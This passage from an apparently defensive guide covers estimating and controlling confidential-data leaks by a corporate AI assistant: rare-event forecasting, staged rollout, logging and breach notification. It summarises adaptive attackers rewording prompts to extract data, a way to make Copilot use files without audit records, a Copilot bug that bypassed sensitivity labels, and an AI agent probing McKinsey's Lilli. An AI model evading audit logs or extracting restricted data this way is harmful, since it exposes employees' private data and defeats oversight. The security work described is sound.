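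The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the real one. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the altered model hardly ever produces a failure that matters in the real model, a few huge weights can dominate the estimate, or the estimate can collapse. For example, an altered assistant might readily quote salaries but never reveal a deal through the wording of a refusal, so the estimate would probably miss that kind of leak.

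Reichherzer and colleagues tested a method that depends less on seeing every kind of failure. It compares a model before and after safety training, then pushes the model in the opposite direction from that training until failures are common. It measures the failure rate at that point and how quickly the rate is changing, and extends the trend back to the real model. They applied the method to insecure code, including code whose running time could reveal a secret. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, including some for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Each measurement needed about 1,000 labelled answers, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. On the same tests, reweighting was sometimes far worse, with one estimate about one-eightieth of the true rate and another 11 times too high. The evidence comes from a single small model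 that wrote short pieces of code.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a second one. Their method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure. Other methods search for inputs that trigger the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that, for the rarest failures, this search often finds no such inputs and then gives an estimate of zero, which Norwell could easily mistake for a good result.

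A company can also extrapolate from its worst test results. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, start from the idea that most of the risk lies in a few very bad questions. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test question, estimate the probability p that the model gives the unwanted answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p).
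3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of questions scoring at least that high.
4. Follow the line to the share that matters in real use, such as the worst question in 100,000.

Suppose p is 0.01% for the worst question in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the straight line, it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, to 5.2 for 10,000 and 3.9 for 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst question in 100,000 is therefore about 2%, which is 20 times the highest in the test.

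When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that later questions come from the same mix as the test questions and that the line stays straight beyond the data. The researchers checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the number of questions tested.

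Most forecasts in the earlier study used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate that chance directly. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a very risky one. This is a much shorter extrapolation than in the earlier study.

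At this accuracy, the true rate could easily be ten leaks a year when the forecast is one. Such a forecast is good enough to choose between two models, but not to show that Norwell has met its limit. Importance sampling and the method of Reichherzer and colleagues also need access to a model's internals or word probabilities, which Norwell may not get from its supplier. None of these studies measured leaks of company documents. If a folder of salary letters is open to everyone by mistake, its contents will leak regularly to people who ask about them, and the model's rare behavior would not help predict this.

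### What testing alone cannot show

Engineers faced the same problem with software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, a tester would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

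Norwell's limits are much less strict, and it can test faster than employees ask questions. If each test takes ten seconds and 100 run at a time, 750,000 tests take 21 hours. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for slow systems that can be tested quickly, but they note that checking whether each output is correct may take longer than producing it. Norwell would struggle to write 750,000 realistic and sufficiently different questions and judge every answer correctly.

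They also reject two shortcuts. The first is to fix faults as they are found and extrapolate the failure rate from the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. Only tests of the final version can show how low Norwell's leak rate is, even if the rate falls with every repair.

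The second shortcut is to test two safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a permission check and a filter each fail once in 1,000 cases, multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. To verify that rate by testing, Norwell would need three million clean tests of the pair. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

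Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered testing and other kinds of evidence and concluded that engineers often can't demonstrate the reliability that critical software requires, even where they might have achieved it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an industrial standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

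### Evidence from the design

People can examine a deterministic check's rules directly, which gives them evidence that a model can't offer. They first need a precise claim to check the rules against. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a useful claim has to be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect. Norwell might claim that "no passage enters the model's input unless everyone who will receive the answer is on its access control list, except during the first minute after a change". Engineers can look for evidence for each part of that claim, whereas "the assistant protects confidential data" is too vague.

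Sometimes they can test every case, and then they don't need the rule of three because there is nothing left to estimate. Norwell has 20,000 employees and 10 million passages, which makes 200 billion pairs of employee and passage. At a million checks a second, software could compare the index's decision with the file store's for every pair in about 56 hours. If the decision depends only on a person's groups and a passage's access list, the software needs to check only each different combination of groups against each different list. With 3,000 combinations and 5,000 lists, that is 15 million checks, which take 15 seconds.

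Some rules, such as those that depend on the time or on a chain of agents, have too many cases to check each one. For these rules, a formal mathematical proof can show that the code never returns a forbidden passage, whatever the input. Both methods depend on assumptions about the rest of the system, which Norwell has to check separately.

| Assumption | How Norwell can check it |
|---|---|
| No other route leads to the model | Engineers review the design and remove the assistant's direct access to the data stores |
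| The recorded permissions match what owners intended | Owners review every pay, health and deal file, and a random sample of project files |
| Changes reach the index within a minute | Software repeatedly withdraws a test account's access and times the effect |
| The running system matches the design | Testers ask about planted facts through the real login |

If owners check 3,000 randomly chosen project files and find none open to the wrong people, probably fewer than 0.1% of all project files are. The assistant's leak rate could still be higher if employees ask about the exposed files more often than about others. For pay files, the limit of 25 in a million would require a random sample so large that it makes more sense to review all of them.

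Evidence from the system's design doesn't cover leaks that the claim leaves out, such as a salary inferred from two budget files the user is allowed to read. Norwell has to test for these leaks with planted facts, so the rule of three applies.

### Attackers who adapt

A random sample of questions, however large, can't put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the average leak rate for questions like those in the sample, but an attacker looks for the worst question. Suppose one wording in 10 million always makes the assistant reveal a salary. A random test of 750,000 wordings would have a 93% chance of missing it. The average leak rate would be 1 in 10 million, well within Norwell's limit, but an attacker who found that wording would succeed every time.

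Attackers may not need to find a perfect wording. In Angell and colleagues' example, 1,000 attempts with the original request would have had about a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, compared with about 75% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't cover attackers who adjust their questions to the model's replies, which they acknowledge real adversaries may do.

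Norwell can sample attackers instead of questions. Its limit for deliberate attempts is a chance of success below 1% in a day, and to show that it meets this limit, it would need 300 testers who each try for a day and all fail. The result would hold only for attackers no more skilled than the testers, and only until one attacker finds a method that others can copy. Using models as attackers costs less, but 300 runs of the same model are likely to try similar attacks and may provide only as much evidence as a few independent testers.

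The type of defense also matters. Liu and colleagues surveyed studies in which adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied text, 33% of those that measured leaked personal identifiers, and 4% of those that measured whether the system blocked access. The first two groups together contain 14 studies, and few studies of any kind tried an adaptive attacker, so the true difference may be smaller. But some difference is likely, because rewording a request doesn't get it past a correct permission check.

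## Detecting and handling leaks after release

No company can run enough tests before release to rule out every leak, and the system keeps changing afterwards as staff connect new data and suppliers update their software. Norwell should therefore release its assistant in stages and keep looking for leaks as long as anyone uses it.

### A staged release

Norwell could start with 200 employees and ordinary project files, where leaks do the least harm. Its 20,000 employees ask 200,000 at-risk questions a year about these files, or 10 each. A group of 200 would therefore ask about 8 every working day, few enough for reviewers to read every answer.

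Over 12 weeks the group would ask about 480 at-risk questions. If the assistant leaked on 1% of them, there would be a 99% chance of at least one leak, so the pilot should reveal a serious fault. But 480 answers without a leak would show only that the leak rate is probably below 0.6%, which isn't enough to confirm that the assistant meets Norwell's limit for project files of 250 in a million (0.025%).

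Norwell should choose pilot users with narrow access from several departments. A pilot among IT staff and senior managers would miss many faults, because people with wide access ask few at-risk questions. At each later stage, Norwell should add either people or data, but not both, so that a new leak has fewer possible causes.

| Stage | Employees | Data | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
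| 1 | 200 with narrow access | Project files | 12 weeks, with the cause of every leak found and repaired |
| 2 | 2,000 | Project files | Withdrawn permissions take effect within a minute, and staff have practised switching off a connector |
| 3 | All 20,000 | Project files | Six months with no more than 25 estimated leaks |
| 4 | Personnel department only | Pay and appraisals added | Owners have reviewed every file, and six months have passed without a pay leak |
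| 5 | All 20,000 | Pay and appraisals, within each person's permissions | A year within the limit before Norwell adds health data |

New restrictions can also be introduced in stages. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) records Copilot's answer to a prompt before adding a restriction, simulates the restriction, then enforces it and repeats the prompt. Bertram warns that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" without any rule that makes Copilot act on the label. Even with a rule in force, restricted material can leak through citations and files that users upload with their prompts.

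### What to log

Suppose a design engineer complains that the purchasing clerk knows their salary and says the assistant revealed it. To find out what happened, Norwell needs a record of every step from the question to the answer.

| Question for the investigator | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and who received the answer? | The signed-in user, the recipients of any message and the readers of any shared document |
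| Whose rights did the system use? | The person and program named in the token, and the person's groups at that moment |
| What did the system retrieve? | Identifiers and versions of the passages, and the access lists that the check used |
| What did it show or send? | The answer, citations and tool calls |
| Which system produced it? | Versions of the model, instructions, index and connector |

According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records include the user, the time, the files and emails that Copilot accessed, their sensitivity labels, any policy that blocked access, and the model version. The records contain only identifiers for the prompt and answer, but Microsoft provides a tool that can display their text.

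Audit logs can also omit files that an AI system has used. In August 2025 Zack Korman described a way to get Copilot to use a file's contents without the file's name appearing in the audit record. After Microsoft fixed this, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or citing it, and found the file in the record. Norwell can run the same test every week with a planted file, because it needs a complete log to investigate a leak and look for others like it.

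A complete log can itself leak company secrets, because it holds a second copy of them. In early 2026 a startup called Codewall used an AI agent to look for security flaws in Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent found 22 access points that required no sign-in, one of which let it send its own commands to the database. The technology news site The Stack reports that this flaw exposed over 46 million chat logs and 728,000 private files, after two hours and $20 of computing. The messages were in plain text and covered topics such as strategy and mergers, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours and said its investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data.

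Norwell can limit this danger by splitting the log in two. One part holds only identifiers, times and versions, and Norwell keeps it for years. It omits file names because a name like "Acquisition of Aldous Valve, board draft 3" is itself restricted. The other part holds the text of questions and answers, encrypted, for 90 days. Only people who may read all the sources of an answer can open its text, so a support contractor can investigate a slow response without seeing anyone's pay. Long retention also creates a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that if records show Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files.

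### Looking for leaks in daily use

Norwell can use the log to check each day's retrievals against the permissions in the original file store. If 100,000 questions a day each retrieve five passages, ordinary code can check the 500,000 decisions in about eight minutes, at 1,000 a second. The check should cover everyone who received the result, as well as the person who asked. Some mismatches will be innocent, because Norwell withdraws access about 200 times a working day and a person may have read a file in the morning and lost access in the afternoon. The times in the log usually settle such cases.

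Replay can't detect an over-broad permission while it is in force, because the file store lists the person as allowed to read the file. Once somebody corrects the permission, replay can find the earlier leaks. For example, if personnel closes a folder of salary letters that had been open to everyone, Norwell can replay the past year's retrievals against the corrected permissions and find everybody whose answers drew on the letters.

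Planted facts can catch some leaks that replay misses, because software can search every outgoing answer and message for a fact such as Tessa Orrin's pay of $84,317. But real employees will seldom trigger this alarm. The 40,000 at-risk pay questions a year average two about each of Norwell's 20,000 employees, and people have even less reason to ask about an invented engineer. Even with two questions a year about Orrin, a leak rate of 1% would produce one detected leak every 50 years on average. Norwell therefore has to use test accounts to ask about her pay.

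A company should run its leak tests after every change of model, index or connector, and also on a schedule, because a cloud supplier may change its software without telling customers. A few questions for each type of data and each storage location are enough to detect a permission check that has stopped working, because a broken check fails every time.

Employees can report leaks that no automated test anticipated. Every answer should have a report button beside it, and reports about restricted data should go to someone with the authority to disconnect that data from the system. Norwell should not discipline an employee for being shown leaked salary information, or the next employee who sees some will not report it.

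### How long a leak can go unnoticed

Reviewers can also read a sample of answers. They can find paraphrases and inferences that replay misses, but small samples find leaks slowly. If the assistant leaks L times per working day, reviewers read a share s of the answers, and they recognize a share c of the leaks they read, the average wait for the first discovery is:

working days = 1 ÷ (L × s × c)

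Suppose Norwell's reviewers read 100 answers a day and recognize 90% of leaks. They could draw the 100 at random from all 100,000 answers or only from the 1,000 answers to at-risk questions.

| Leak rate on at-risk questions | Leaks a year | Average wait, sampling all answers | Average wait, sampling at-risk answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 111 working days | 1 working day |
| 0.1% | 250 | 4.4 years | 11 working days |
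| 200 in a million | 50 | 22 years | 56 working days |
| 4 in a million | 1 | 1,111 years | 11 years |

There is a 5% chance that the wait is at least three times as long. At a 1% leak rate, sampling from all answers would take more than five months on average to find a leak, and by then Norwell would have deleted the text of the earliest leaks.

On average, 1 ÷ (s × c) leaks occur up to and including the first one discovered, whatever the leak rate. This comes to 1,111 leaks when reviewers sample from all answers and 11 when they sample from at-risk ones. To find the at-risk questions, software can rerun each search overnight without the permission filter, inside a closed system, and record only whether restricted passages ranked near the top. Reviewers should still read a few of the other answers in case this selection misses a leak.

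Even the better sample is almost useless for detecting leaks of pay data, where Norwell accepts one leak a year. Sampling can show that a system leaks far more than its limit allows, but to detect rare leaks, Norwell has to rely on scheduled tests and on checks that cover every retrieval.

### The Copilot failure of early 2026

Microsoft lets companies write a rule that keeps Copilot from processing any email or document with a given sensitivity label. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working on a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

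For several weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders even though their labels should have prevented it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the behavior |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues an advisory and starts deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault |
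| 10 February | Microsoft says the fix is still rolling out, and around this time dates the fault to 21 January |
| 18 February | BleepingComputer brings the fault to public attention, and Microsoft says it is contacting some affected users |
| 20 February | Microsoft says the fix has reached most affected environments |

The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* points out that 21 January could be when an update broke the rule or only when users first reported the problem, so the fault may have started earlier. According to TechInformed, Microsoft did not say in its public notices how many organizations or emails were involved.

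The advisory attracted little notice for two weeks, perhaps because it described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" and didn't mention that a security rule had failed. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that the fault affected its author's organization, but the author noticed nothing until a reader left a comment. A scheduled test would have caught the fault. The same source calls Sent Items an obvious place to test such a rule, since confidential messages end up there.

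Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". In the same statement, which also appears in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that users had written the emails themselves. It said its access controls had remained intact, but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

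Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, calls this true but irrelevant, because the companies' rules barred the AI from processing the emails regardless of what the user was allowed to read. The OECD's public incident database classes the fault as a violation of privacy rights in its entry *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, though an AI wrote the entry and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

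On the published evidence, the Copilot bug CW1226324 was a failed control and not a leak, because employees who read summaries of their own email learn nothing they weren't authorized to know. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* suggests the problem may be minor, but notes that Microsoft stores prompts and responses and that administrators can view them. If an administrator without clearance had read a stored summary of a legal memo, the bug would have caused a leak. By contrast, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that faulty advice from Meta's AI agent did expose data to staff who weren't authorized to see it.

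Freestone also objects that the labels, the rules and the AI all belonged to one platform, so customers had no independent check when the platform failed. Freestone works for Kiteworks, which sells such a check. The argument is reasonable, because two systems from different suppliers are less likely to break in the same update. But Freestone exaggerates in writing that everything broke. Microsoft says the file permissions, which were on the same platform, still worked and kept the emails from reaching other people.

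### When a deterministic check fails

The label rule was a deterministic check, and a bug made it fail every time for the affected folders. A model that leaks on 1% of questions leaks steadily, but a permission check may leak nothing for years and then, after one faulty update, leak to everyone who asks.

Suppose an update disables the check on Norwell's pay data, and the assistant leaks salaries at the same rate as it did from the open folder of salary letters, 5 an hour or 40 a day. Microsoft published its advisory 13 days after the first customer reports, and nine of those were working days. Over the same period, Norwell would have 360 pay leaks, compared with its allowance of one a year.

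Norwell can use this to decide how often to test. If it expects one such failure every ten years, its limit of one pay leak a year allows at most ten leaks per failure, assuming no pay data leaks in any other way. At 5 leaks an hour, Norwell has two working hours to notice the failure and disconnect the data. Daily tests would be too slow. With hourly tests, the next test comes 30 minutes after the failure on average and an hour at most, which leaves at least an hour to respond.

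### Responding to a leak

The person on duty should disconnect the affected data before investigating. Norwell needs a separate off switch for each connector and each class of data, because people will hesitate to turn off the whole assistant over one leaked salary. Each switch must also clear stored answers and agents' notes, or the assistant may keep repeating the salary from them. At the same time, someone has to stop the automatic deletion of logs.

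Investigators then identify the people whose information leaked and the people who received it. They should also search for other leaks with the same cause, since the reported leak is unlikely to be the first. If the salary came from an offer letter in a folder open to all staff, they list every answer that drew on that folder while it was open. If an answer was emailed or added to a shared document, they also have to find the copies and ask the recipients to delete them.

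After the repair, Norwell adds the case and similar ones to its tests. For example, a company affected by CW1226324 should test labeled emails in every mail folder, not just the two that failed. The data can go back online once the new tests pass when run through the real login.

### Whom to notify

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, unauthorized disclosure of personal data is a breach even if the data stays inside the company. Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires a company to notify the authority of a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people concerned, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains.

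At Norwell, a leak of a colleague's diagnosis would probably require both notices. The case is less clear if a single clerk saw a salary and reported it at once, and the legal department should record its reasons whether or not it decides to notify. The price offered for Aldous Valve isn't personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply to it, though other laws may. The 72 hours include weekends, so if Norwell discovers a leak at four on Friday afternoon, the deadline is four on Monday afternoon.

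These rules may soon become looser. LexBlog (2025) describes a proposal that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when a high risk is likely. The EU's member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, and negotiations on the final text come next (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). No obligation had changed by early November (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), so Norwell should plan for 72 hours.

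Some sectors have their own rules, such as HIPAA, which covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors in the United States. Norwell's sick-leave records would mostly fall outside it, but a hospital with a similar assistant would have to tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. If 500 or more people are affected, it must also notify the health department within the same period. For smaller breaches, it has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to do so, according to Accountable's *Understanding HIPAA Breach Notification Rule*. A breach counts as discovered once the hospital would have known of it with reasonable diligence, so leaving logs unread doesn't extend the deadline.

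HIPAA also makes exceptions for some internal mistakes. The US health department's *Breach Notification Rule* does not count unintentional access as a breach if the staff member was acting in good faith and within the scope of their authority. That might cover a nurse whose question brings up the wrong patient's record, but probably not a canteen worker who receives the same record.

### When the leak budget runs out

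Once leaks of project files reach Norwell's limit of 50 in a year, the company should add no employees, data or tools to the assistant until it has repaired the causes and the tests pass. Permission reviews continue during this pause, and current users keep the assistant unless the leaks are still happening. If leaks continue after the repairs, Norwell returns to the previous stage of the rollout.

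The count has to include leaks that nobody found. If reviewers read 10% of at-risk answers, recognize 90% of the leaks in them, and find two, the best estimate of the total is 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9), or about 22. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 80, so Norwell can't be sure it is within its limit of 50. It should read more answers before it widens access.

Norwell accepts one leak of health data in ten years, so a single leak uses up the whole ten-year allowance. A system exactly at that limit would have about a 10% chance of a leak in any given year, so one leak doesn't prove that the system is worse than Norwell assumed. Stopping is still sensible, because a needless pause only delays the rollout by a few weeks.

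The owners of the data should decide what counts against the budget, not the department that runs the assistant. If each leak delays the rollout, the department has a reason to classify leaks as something else. The owners should also have to agree before the rollout resumes.
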